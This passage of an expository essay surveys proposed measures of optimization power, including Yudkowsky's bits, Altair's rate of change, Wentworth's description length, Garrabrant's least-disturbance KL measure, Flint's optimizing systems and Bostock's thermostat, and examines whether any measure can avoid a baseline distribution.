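Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the score unchanged. But the formula fails in its purpose, which was to give more credit for the second-best of three outcomes when it is almost as good as the best. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the best and second-best together always make up the whole total, and the second-best always scores zero. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0 bits and the gamble scores 0.40, so the ranking is still wrong.

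MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula for another reason. They thought an imaginary outcome with a hugely negative utility and no chance of occurring would make the score arbitrarily low. This isn't right for the formula as they wrote it. If the imaginary outcome has utility −1,000,000, the three real outcomes are about a million units above it, so their weights become almost equal and the scores return to 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. Adding the imaginary outcome therefore cancels the effect of the utilities and restores Yudkowsky's measure.

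Their worry does apply to a simpler ratio, which divides the action's expected utility above the worst outcome by the baseline's. An action that makes the middle outcome certain gives 3/2.33, or 0.36 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome with utility −1,000 changes the ratio to 1,003/1,002.33, or about 0.001 bits. Both versions can be ruled out because an outcome that never happens can change the score.

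### Altair's rate of change

In 2012, Altair wanted a measure of optimization at each moment, based on how fast expected utility (EU) is changing. He set two criteria. The measure should be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling, and constant positive optimization should make expected utility grow exponentially, since he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and get increasing returns. Dividing the rate of change by expected utility meets the second criterion but gives the wrong sign when expected utility is negative. He therefore divided by its absolute value:

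OP = (rate of change of EU) / |EU|

If expected utility is 100 and rising by 2 a day, it is growing at 2 percent a day, and at a constant 2 percent it would double about every 35 days. Adding 900 to every utility changes no preference but reduces the growth rate to 0.2 percent. Subtracting 99 instead raises the rate to 200 percent, and subtracting 100 leaves it undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

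Altair knew about the problem and disliked the absolute value, which he called "totally ad hoc". He defended the measure by suggesting that utility might have a natural zero after all. An optimizer with no resources can't do anything, so having no resources could count as zero. A commenter answered that this confuses the utility of the present state with the means of improving future states, and that people who give a stubbed toe a negative utility are comparing it with not stubbing the toe. The commenter suggested two baselines that could serve as the zero if the measure needs one: the expected utility of a world without the agent, or of one where the agent acts at random.

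The same commenter preferred the plain rate of change, without the exponential criterion. Expected utility can grow exponentially because the optimizer is getting stronger, so a constant amount of optimization should produce slower growth. This seems the better view, since a measure that stays constant while an optimizer improves itself would not reflect the improvement.

### Utility as code length

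johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, found a way to express utility itself in bits. (The username belongs to the researcher John Wentworth.) Imagine a code for states of the world that gives short descriptions to the states someone wants and long ones to the rest. For a person who wants a house, states with a finished house get short codes and states with piles of lumber get long ones, so building the house shortens the description.

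An efficient code gives an outcome of probability P a description of −log₂ P bits. We can therefore choose a code by choosing probabilities, and johnswentworth makes them grow exponentially with utility:

P(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z

Here α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average length of the description under an action is then

average length = log₂ Z − α · (expected utility)

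Maximizing expected utility is therefore equivalent to minimizing the average description length. With utilities 0, 3 and 4 and α = 1, the codes are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long, and the baseline averages 2.31 bits. The certain middle outcome saves 0.67 bits from the baseline, while the gamble adds 0.33, so the actions are in the right order.

The average length also equals the entropy of the results plus their KL divergence from the distribution P. The certain middle outcome and the gamble both have a KL divergence of 1.64 bits, but the middle outcome has an entropy of 0 and the gamble has an entropy of 1 bit. In this example, all of the gamble's disadvantage comes from its unpredictability.

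But the number of bits is arbitrary, because doubling every utility, or doubling α, raises the saving from 0.67 bits to 1.33 without changing any preference. johnswentworth pointed out that each utility function has a different code for each α. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that the extra bits are just extra units of expected utility, so they give no independent scale.

A commenter on that post suggested that real systems don't always choose the best option but favor better ones to a limited degree, as in exponential models of imperfect choice. Observing such a system would fix a scale for utility, because its choices would show how large a difference in utity has to be before the system reliably acts on it. The scale would then describe how decisive the system is, and a more decisive system would be assigned more bits for the same result. Someone asked in reply where the scale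 would come from in general, and nobody answered.

In the comments on johnswentworth's post, localdeity raised a related objection, using the example of a world with 2^100 states in which someone dislikes a quarter of the states and likes the rest. Moving from a random state to a random liked one shrinks the space by only 0.42 bits, however much the person cares. johnswentworth considered this a feature, because such a person is easy to satisfy. He added that a change in utility is "large" or "small" only compared with other changes in the same utility function.

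localdeity answered by splitting the liked states into two halves, with utilities 1 and 2, which supplies such a comparison. If the disliked states have utility 0, moving to a random liked state raises expected utility by 0.375, which is about a third of the difference between the two kinds of liked state. If they have utility −100, it raises expected utility by about 25 times that difference. The space shrinks by 0.42 bits in both cases. So the count of states misses something real about the preferences, while the code length includes it only after someone picks α.

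### Standard deviations above the baseline

Other commenters gave up on bits. Under Altair's 2012 post, Alex Mennen proposed dividing the gain in expected utility by a standard deviation, taken over the expected utilities of the agent's options. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a version that uses the baseline distribution of utility:

OP = (EU of the action − EU of the baseline) / (standard deviation of utility in the baseline)

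In the example, the standard deviation is 1.70. Getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0.39, and the gamble scores −0.20. Adding a constant or rescaling doesn't change these scores, and neither does including an imaginary outcome with probability zero.

This measure is the best behaved so far, but it loses much of what made bits attractive. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. If success has a baseline probability of 1/1,024, achieving it for certain scores about 32 standard deviations. At a probability of 2^−20, it scores about 1,024. Going from 10 bits to 20 therefore multiplies the score by about 32 instead of doubling it. Scores also don't add across independent tasks. A gain of one standard deviation on each of two similar tasks is a total gain of only 1.41 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of the total is smaller than the sum of the two tasks' standard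 deviations. And if baseline utility follows a power law where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², its standard deviation is infinite and every finite gain scores zero.

### Seven conditions

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to find out what a good measure could look like at all. Their model was Claude Shannon's theory of information, which starts from a few reasonable conditions and derives a formula for entropy. They wrote down seven conditions for a measure that takes a baseline, an action's distribution over outcomes, and a utility function:

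1. Continuity: small changes in any of the three inputs cause small changes in the score.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to every utility changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
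6. Convex-linearity: if someone tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, and likewise for unequal odds.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The last condition is informal. "Not weird" excludes measures that depend on outcomes that never happen, and "interesting" means that the measure should provide information that expected utility doesn't.

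The measures discussed so far compare as follows in the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4:

| Measure | Certain middle outcome | Even gamble | Baseline left alone | Conditions that fail among the first six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's average bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Utility counted from the worst outcome | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Gain divided by the size of baseline EU (after Altair) | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0 | 3 |
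| Bits of description saved, with α = 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | 2 |
| Standard deviations of gain | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0 | None, if baseline utility varies |

Yudkowsky's measure fails continuity because of ties. As the utility of the middle outcome rises from 3 toward 4, the best outcome still scores 1.58 bits. When the two utilities become equal, its score drops to 0.58 bits.

Conditions 4 and 5 are open to dispute. A commenter imagined someone who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the conditions require it to score higher, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. According to the reply, optimization power might indeed measure a result's difficulty rather than its desirability, but we may want to credit only useful optimization. Yudkowsky's bits measure rarity, which is closer to difficulty, whereas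 conditions 4 and 5 require a measure of desirability.

### Why only expected utility is left

Their Proposition 1 is that only measures that amount to expected utility on a new scale satisfy the first six conditions. The three outcomes are enough to show why.

By convex-linearity, the score of any gamble is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst has an expected utility of 3, the same as the middle outcome's. The two must also have the same score. If the gamble scored higher, we could make it very slightly worse and, by continuity, it would still score higher than the middle outcome despite its lower expected utility, which strict monotonicity forbids. The same argument in reverse shows that the gamble can't score lower. The middle outcome's score is therefore three quarters of the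 way from the worst outcome's score to the best's, just as its utility is.

Nothing in this argument is special to three outcomes. The general proof uses a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, by which two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. Condition 4 then fixes the constant by setting the baseline's score to zero. The result is

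OP = k · (EU of the action − EU of the baseline)

where k is a positive number that may depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. Conditions 2 and 3 require k to halve when all utilities double, and to stay the same when a constant is added to them.

Dividing by the standard deviation is one way to choose k. The same commenter also suggests dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives a perfect result a score of 1, the middle outcome 0.4 and the gamble −0.2. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst utilities also works, but then adding an imaginary terrible outcome pushes every score toward zero.

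(Strictly, the conditions can hold together only if we exclude the utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Shrinking all utilities toward zero never changes a score, but at zero itself every action has the same expected utility, so by condition 4 the score has to jump to zero.)

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the proposition moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet the first six conditions and still be interesting. It isn't a proof, because k might depend on the baseline in some illuminating way. For example, we could choose k so that reaching the best outcome for certain always scores that outcome's optimization power in bits, 1.58 here. But that brings back the problem with ties, since k would jump when the second-best outcome becomes as good as the best.

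For a single task, k doesn't affect which action scores higher. It matters when we compare different tasks, and one commenter doubted that such comparisons make sense. Suppose two identical agents have different goals, one easy and one practically impossible. A universal scale could give them equal scores because they are the same agent, or give the first a higher score because it succeeds. The reply was that the agent with the easy goal probably does have more optimization power. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that the measure concerns results, but it doesn't help us choose k.

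### Garrabrant's least disturbance

One way out is to give up convex-linearity. Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the classification of Goodhart effects, suggested starting with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether for good or ill. The amount of optimization is then the *least* disturbance of the baseline that would give an expected result at least as good. Someone who changes a great deal but could have done as well with a small change gets credit only for the small one. *Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence as the measure of disturbance:

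OP = the smallest D(p‖p′) among all distributions p′ with at least the action's expected utility

Suppose there are two outcomes, success and failure, with a baseline of 50/50, and an action raises the chance of success to 90 percent. No distribution with a lower chance of success does as well, so p′ is 90/10 and the score is

½ · log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ · log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits

Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit for success and 0 for failure, for an average of 0.9.

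The order of the two distributions matters a great deal here:

| Chance of success | Yudkowsky's average | D(p‖p′), the stated order | D(p′‖p), the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite | 1 |

In the stated order, D(p‖p′) is infinite whenever p′ gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the baseline. An optimizer that turns a fair coin toss into certain success would therefore have infinite optimization power. In the reverse order, D(p′‖p), the same optimizer scores exactly 1 bit, as it does in Yudkowsky's measure. Developers use this reverse order when they measure a trained language model's KL divergence from its starting model.

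The stated order also barely depends on how rare success was. If a room has a 1/2048 chance of being tidy and a robot raises this to 50 percent, D(p‖p′) is 0.99 bits. If the chance was only 2^−20, the score is still about 1 bit. The reverse order gives 4.5 and 9 bits, and Yudkowsky's average gives 5.5 and 10. A measure of how improbable a good result would have been should distinguish these two rooms, so the reverse order seems better, although it becomes infinite if the baseline gives success no chance.

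In the earlier example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, always producing the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3, but it changes the baseline far more than that requires. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from worst to best, give the same expected utility and are the closest to the baseline that do so in the stated order. The score is therefore 0.14 bits. In the reverse order, the closest distribution is slightly different and the score is 0.12 bits.

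Garrabrant's rule gives a score of zero to any action that lowers expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel instead gave these actions negative scores, equal in size to the least disturbance needed to turn the action's distribution into one as good as the baseline. The even gamble scores −0.02 bits. They state that the combined measure satisfies the first five conditions, but the negative scores violate strict monotonicity. An action that produces the middle outcome 67 percent of the time and the worst otherwise has an expected utility of 2.01, slightly higher than the gamble's 2, but its score is lower, at −0.04 bits.

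A footnote in the same post contains a version without this fault. It measures harm by the smallest disturbance of the *baseline* that makes expected utility at least as low, so two harmful actions with equal expected utility get the same score. This version had been set aside because the measure was meant for accidental damage, and this version seemed suited to deliberate harm.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel left open how a measure should behave over a series of tasks. Shannon required the information in independent events to add up, as bits of optimization power do. Garrabrant's measure can fail to add up. Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent on each of two independent tasks, and utility is the number of successes. The reverse order gives 1.06 bits for both tasks, twice the 0.53 for one. The stated order gives 1.25 bits, less than twice the 0.74 for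 one, because treating the tasks separately is not the least disruptive way to reach the same expected number of successes.

None of these repairs removes the baseline. Utilities measure how much better one outcome is than another, but a baseline is still needed to specify what would have happened otherwise. Altair's rate of change compares expected utility with its value a moment earlier, the code length has to be shorter than some other average length, and the remaining measures include the baseline distribution in their formulas. Under the earlier baseline, in which the worst of the three outcomes has probability 3/4 and the others 1/8 each, expected utility is 0.875, so the even gamble, at 2, becomes an improvement and its score rises from −0.20 standard deviations to +0.73.

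### Do optimizers need utilities?

Altair no longer thinks the missing utilities are a defect. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he distinguished agency from optimization, which he takes to be a state moving up an ordering. Agents need utilities because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose five states rank A < B < C < D < E, and an agent can choose either a 30 percent chance of B and a 70 percent chance of D, or a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of E. It can't decide without knowing how much better E is than D, D than B, and B than A.

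Altair thought that gradient descent and natural selection make no such choice. Gradient descent follows the slope downward, and natural selection produces random mutations, some of which die out. He didn't rule out describing these processes as calculating an expected utility, but he had never needed to. One participant in the discussion replied that if optimization concerns only orderings, the supposed deficiency of Yudkowsky's definition may not be so serious.

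*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post from the 2024 AI Safety Camp, responds that most interesting environments are uncertain to an observer, so the difficulty returns when we compare optimizers. Suppose one agent reaches the best of four states half the time and the third best half the time, while another reaches the second best 99 percent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. If the states have utilities 10, 9, 1 and 0, the second agent does better, with an expected utility of 8.91 against 5.5. If the utilities are 10, 2, 1 and 0, which leaves the ordering of the states unchanged, the first does better, with 5.5 against 1.98.

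We could compare the two agents by their average bits. If the four states are equally likely in the baseline, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. But the post points out that averaging bits amounts to maximizing a numerical reward, and argues that the ordering therefore probably contributes little. The same problem arises when a state improves and later gets worse. An ordering lets us identify the best, worst or median state over that period, but an average over time needs numbers.

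An ordering does settle some uncertain cases. If one arm is at least as likely as another to reach the top slot, the top two slots, the top three and so on, its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the ordering, and its average bits are at least as high under any baseline. The remaining cases don't arise in Altair's work because he has studied only deterministic systems, where each starting state leads to a single sequence of states, so there are no gambles to compare.

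## Can optimization be defined without a baseline distribution?

All the measures described so far compare a result with a probability distribution. Some researchers have tried to do without one by studying how a system moves and responds to disturbances or by counting the work that a result takes.

### Bottle caps and backups

Part of the motivation for avoiding a baseline is that baselines can credit the wrong things. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan criticized definitions under which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal does better than it would with the system absent or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets that condition because it keeps the water in. If an open bottle had a 1/1,024 chance of staying full on a bumpy drive, the cap would score 10 bits. Filan also gave the example of someone trying to make money, who would earn nothing without a liver, so the liver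 seems to be optimizing their bank balance.

Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that such definitions also miss real optimizers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented stories in which someone acts freely, although a hidden backup would have forced the same act otherwise. Suppose a second tidying robot waits in a cupboard and will tidy the room if the first one fails. The room would then be tidy even without the first robot, so the first robot scores zero bits although it does all the tidying.

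Filan later wrote that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". One way to apply this idea is to define an optimizer by its internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines it as a system that internally searches for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition needs no baseline, but it only determines whether a system is an optimizer, not how strongly it optimizes. It also excludes evolution, which doesn't explicitly represent an objective.

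### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) considers the whole system instead of an optimizer inside it. An *optimizing system* tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if it is disturbed on the way. The definition doesn't single out an optimizer, so applying it doesn't require imagining the system without one.

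His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still converges to 1.414, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer.

Flint counts every number the variable can hold as a starting point, but the program he gives has a smaller basin. It reaches the square root of two from starting points between just above zero and about 15.8. From −1 it goes to minus the square root of two, which minimizes the function equally well. The function is flat at zero, so the program stops there. From 30, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate grows without limit.

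We can find these limits by running the program, without knowing what anyone expects. But we still have to choose how to measure the size of the basin. Suppose the target is any estimate within 0.001 of the right answer. By length, the target is about 1/7,900 of the interval from 0 to 15.8, or 13 bits. By the number of values a computer can store, which are denser near zero, it is about 1/17,000, or 14 bits.

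A building crew in a closed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint is also an optimizing system. If someone removes a wall overnight, the crew puts it back. A tree is an optimizing system too, because it keeps growing toward full size after losing a branch, or even after someone cuts it down to the base. Billiard balls and satellites are not optimizing systems. Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

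The bottle cap fails Flint's test too. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside doesn't go back in. Flint compares Filan's question about the liver to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and no single part of it has to do the optimizing.

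We can rule out the bottle cap as an optimizing system without measuring anything, because its target and basin are the same set. That test doesn't rule out the universe, which drifts toward maximum disorder, because the most disordered states are only some of its possible states. Flint still excludes it, or at most calls it an extremely weak optimizing system, because those states make up almost the entire basin. He needs a way of weighting states to say "almost the entire", and a baseline distribution provides one.

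### Which disturbances count?

Flint describes optimizing systems by three properties. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides clearly into the robot and the vase, while a tree doesn't divide clearly. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change makes a ball in a valley roll to a different place.

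Comparing the robustness of two systems requires weighting the different perturbations they might face. In Flint's example, a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, with or without a robot whose goal is to get it there. Flint calls the system with the robot more robust because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But he notes that the robot also adds weaknesses, because one wrong bit in its memory may disable it or reverse its goal.

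Suppose that each disturbance is either a barrier or one flipped bit. The robot overcomes every barrier but survives only a fifth of the flips. A ball on its own never gets past a barrier, but flipped bits don't affect it because it has no memory. If the two kinds of disturbance are equally common, the system with the robot succeeds 60 percent of the time and the ball alone 50 percent. If nine disturbances in ten are flipped bits, the system with the robot succeeds 28 percent of the time and the ball alone 90 percent. The ranking of the two systems therefore depends on the chosen mix of disturbances.

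A reviewer of the essay called its clause about disturbances redundant, since a disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point. Without the clause, the definition describes an *attractor*, a standard concept in the mathematics of systems that change over time. Flint acknowledges that the definition is close to this concept. The reviewer is right about a single disturbance, but when disturbances are repeated, their size and frequency also matter.

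The reviewer's larger complaint was that the definition ignores learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Bacteria and runaway global warming also fit Flint's description, but they call for quite different precautions. Adding learning to the definition would mean choosing a range of worlds as well as a range of starting states.

Altair thought Flint's framework helped with Demski's worry that we must identify an agent before we can remove it from the picture. The framework considers every possible trajectory of the system instead of deleting part of it, so we don't need to draw a line around the agent. But the other trajectories then provide the comparison, and any numerical measure of optimization depends on how we weight them.

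### A state that moves up an ordering

Flint noticed that making money doesn't quite fit his own definition of optimization, because a bank balance has no upper limit and so no final target. Altair's definition can cover such goals because it only requires a state to move up an ordering.

In *Draft Introduction to Optimization*, Altair imagines a foggy planet covered in craters. Space probes land all over it and roll together into clusters. If lower ground ranks higher, each probe moves up the ordering as it rolls. A commenter suspected that a solar flare would also count as an optimization process. Altair was content with that, since he treats agents as a narrower class and wants to understand optimization processes in general first.

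Altair explicitly uses a baseline to measure how far a state has risen. His *relative optimization* is the difference in optimization power between two states. Moving the ball from the fifth-best slot to the second-best scores 1.32 bits on the level tray, 3 bits on the tray that tilts toward the bad end and 0.22 bits on the tray that tilts toward the good end. The ball moves up the ordering in all three cases, but the baseline determines how many bits the move scores. A ball that stays where it is scores zero, so an idle process no longer gets a positive score just for being in a good position by luck.

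Altair chooses a baseline for the probes that reflects ignorance of the craters. Someone who knew the landscape would expect each probe to roll downhill, and would find little optimization if they used that expectation as the baseline. He accepts that there is "not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization", since the result depends on what we want to compare with.

A companion draft, *The Optimization Toolbox* (2023), deals with systems whose states tend to rise anyway. It takes the rise from one starting state and subtracts the average rise over a set of starting states, perhaps all of them. Suppose a funnel-shaped tray always guides the ball to the best slot, and we still use the level tray's probabilities to calculate bits. The average rise over the eight possible starts is 1.91 bits. A ball that starts in the worst slot rises by 3 bits and scores 1.09, while one that starts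 in the second-best slot rises by 1 bit and scores −0.91.

Each score is a difference from the average over all eight starts, so the scores would average zero on any tray. The measure can identify an unusual journey on this tray, but we would have to compare the tray with others to attribute any optimization to the tray itself.

Altair's definition also needs a limit on the choice of ordering, since otherwise we can always put a system's latest state at the top. This is the problem of the 30 coin flips again. *Detecting Optimization* (2023), another of Altair's drafts, also answers it by comparing hypotheses. If one coin in a million always lands heads, 20 heads in a row raise the odds that we have such a coin to about even. A coin that had to produce one particular jumbled sequence is far less likely to begin with.

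Altair suggests weighting the hypotheses by program length. This is the universal prior again, now used to decide which ordering is plausible. His definition lets us identify when a state has risen without assigning any probabilities, but only once someone has chosen the ordering.

Researchers still disagree about how to define optimization. *Order-theoretic optimization* defends orderings as a general starting point for theorems that could later apply to particular AI systems. *Defining optimization* says that "optimizing system" has no accepted formal definition, and that even a precise one might not let anyone decide particular cases in practice.

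### Bostock's thermostat

Bostock's *Defining Optimization in a Deeper Way* (2022) and its sequels set out to avoid null actions and uncertainty. The method is to disturb a system slightly and see how much of the disturbance remains later. We compare what happens when the optimizer responds with what happens when we hold its response fixed. In bits, this comparison is

optimization = log₂( |dy/dx| with the response fixed / |dy/dx| with the response free )

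Here x is the state at the time of the disturbance and y is a later state. The slope dy/dx is how much y changes per unit of a very small change in x.

In the thermostat example, x is the temperature of a room now and y is its temperature an hour later. Suppose a draft cools the room by 0.1 degrees. If the heater ran exactly as it would have without the draft, the room would still be 0.08 degrees too cold after an hour. When the thermostat responds, the room is only 0.01 degrees too cold. The thermostat has reduced the remaining disturbance by a factor of 8, which is 3 bits.

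A thermostat that ignores the temperature scores zero. One with its wires crossed, which leaves the room 0.16 degrees too cold, scores −1 bit. One that completely cancels the draft's effect scores infinity.

The comparison uses what the heater would have done without the draft, so nobody has to decide what counts as the heater doing nothing. The result also stays the same if we describe temperature on a different scale. Any smooth change of scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor, which cancels, even if the new scale stretches some temperatures more than others. In Bertrand's problem, by contrast, each way of describing a random chord gave a different baseline.

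The measure also correctly gives the bottle cap a score of zero. The cap does the same thing if we nudge the water inside the bottle, so holding its response fixed changes nothing.

But we still have to say what stays fixed. Suppose the room has a hot-water radiator. If we hold its heat output fixed, 0.08 degrees of the disturbance remain. If we hold the water temperature fixed, the radiator gives off more heat in a colder room, and perhaps only 0.04 degrees remain, so the same thermostat scores 2 bits instead of 3.

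Filan's backup problem also applies here. If a second thermostat takes over whenever the first fails to respond, holding the first one's response fixed makes no difference to the room, so the first thermostat scores zero. If we hold both responses fixed, the pair scores 3 bits. We therefore have to decide which devices belong to the optimizer before we can calculate its score.

The score also depends on the length of time measured. If the same proportions hold every hour, the thermostat scores 3 bits after one hour and 6 after two. And because the disturbance is very small, the score describes only the current conditions. On a bitterly cold night, the heater may already be at full power and unable to respond to a further drop in temperature. The thermostat then scores zero, although the heater is keeping the room from freezing. Flint's wide range of starts would show how the system behaves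 in milder weather, which a tiny disturbance on that night can't do.

*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay, also looks for an alternative to improbability. It speculates that the optimization in discussions of AI risk involves two levels, with one constraint acting on another. For example, a bottle cap constrains the water in a bottle, and a person who replaces lost caps constrains the caps.

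### Effort instead of rarity

In the two-button example, the best world scores 10 bits and the taco 1 bit, although both buttons are equally easy to press.

If we count the agent's two possible actions instead of the 1,024 worlds, pressing the better button scores 1 bit and pressing the other scores zero. Neither score includes the work of making the buttons. Someone may have spent years building a machine that can deliver the best world, while the person using it only chooses which button to press.

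Yudkowsky accounted for effort by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Optimization power still depends on the baseline, which can now change which of two machines scores higher. Suppose machine A reaches 10 bits in an hour and machine B reaches 20 bits in an hour and a half. B scores higher, with 13.3 bits an hour to A's 10. If we make the list of equally likely outcomes 2^20 times as long, with all the new outcomes ranked at the bottom, both machines gain 20 bits without doing anything differently. A then scores higher, with 30 bits an hour to B's 26.7.

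Dividing by resources also penalizes long searches. Best-of-n selection averages 0.49 bits per draw with 8 draws but only about 0.01 with 1,024, even though the method is the same.

Counting only trials or time avoids these problems when two methods reach the same result. In the row of 1,024 heights with a single peak, blind search needs roughly 26 times as many looks on average as repeated halving, and this comparison doesn't require a probability distribution over the final positions.

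Whether halving is better than blind search depends on which resource we choose to count. Halving needs fewer looks in total, but it takes about ten rounds because each comparison depends on the last. With 1,024 machines, blind search can look at every position at once and finish in one round.

Commenters in the thread *How to measure optimisation power* argued over whether optimization power already includes such limits. One answered the complaint about exhaustive search with the example of an AI that someone will destroy in a year unless it produces something. If it spends the year searching and produces nothing, it scores zero. Another objected that ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search give different scores, so the measure isn't well defined without a time limit. The answer was that the measure applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and fails only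 if we want to score an algorithm on its own.

That answer works for a particular machine on a particular task, but another comment in the thread shows that the score reveals little about ability. Suppose one program must find the number y that makes x + y equal z, and another must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. If each problem has one right answer among 2^1,000 candidates, both programs score 1,000 bits for finding it. But subtraction solves the first problem at once, while nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. Ord made a similar point by comparing bit strings.

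One remedy is to test a system on many tasks. A participant in the thread recalled a suggestion to measure the capacity to achieve narrow goals across a standard set of environments. Another recommended a formal definition of universal intelligence, but noted that it "requires a prior over environments". The mix of tasks in a test also weights the score, even if the examiner never calls the weights probabilities. A test with ten puzzles and one driving task can rank systems differently from a test with one puzzle and ten driving tasks.

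A third idea was to have the optimizers compete in a shared environment and see which one is left at the end. This ranks them without a prior over environments, but it requires a particular environment and set of opponents. The commenter also had to assume that when two optimizers differ greatly in rank, the stronger one nearly always wins. No such ranking exists if the results are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors.

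### Is there always a hidden prior?

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that every measure ends up using a baseline, which they called a "counterfactual prior". They compared attempts to avoid a baseline with the dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians, in which Bayesians accuse frequentists of hiding their assumptions.

We can prove a version of this claim for scores that depend only on the outcome. Suppose a scoring rule for a finite list of ranked outcomes gives the worst outcome zero and each better outcome a higher score. We can define a baseline in which an outcome with score s has tail probability 2^−s. Each outcome's probability is then its tail probability minus that of the next better outcome, and the best outcome's probability is its whole tail probability. These probabilities are positive because the tail probabilities fall as outcomes improve,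 and they add up to 1 because the worst outcome's tail probability is 1. The scoring rule is therefore identical to optimization power with this baseline, and no other baseline gives the same scores.

Suppose a teacher awards 0 points for the worst slot of the tray, 1 for the next, and so on up to 7 for the best. These points equal bits of optimization power under a prior that gives the worst slot probability 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, with 1/128 for each of the two best slots. But the teacher hasn't claimed that an unsteered ball would land in the worst slot half the time. Every such score matches a prior, but that prior need not describe what would have happened without steering, so the proof doesn't justify the commenter's word "counterfactual".

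Flint's ratio of target to basin fits the argument better. The 13 bits for the square-root program equal the optimization power of a correct estimate if the baseline puts the variable at a random point between 0 and 15.8. Flint's yes-or-no verdict on the bottle cap doesn't depend on a baseline. Altair's statement that a state has risen doesn't either, because it holds under every baseline.

Bostock's measure doesn't need a prior, but it still needs a counterfactual. Suppose we know only that the draft was small. Whatever distribution describes our uncertainty about its size, the thermostat makes the entropy of the later temperature 3 bits lower than it would be if the heater's response were fixed. But we still have to compare the actual room with one where the heater behaves as if there had been no draft.

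The proof doesn't cover counts of effort, because they depend on more than the outcome. Halving and blind search end at the same peak, so they have the same optimization power under any baseline over positions, but halving takes about 20 looks and blind search takes about 512. The 512 is an average under the assumption that the peak is equally likely to be anywhere in the row. If the peak always lay among the first eight positions, a search that read the heights from left to right would need at most nine looks, and halving would no longer be the faster method.
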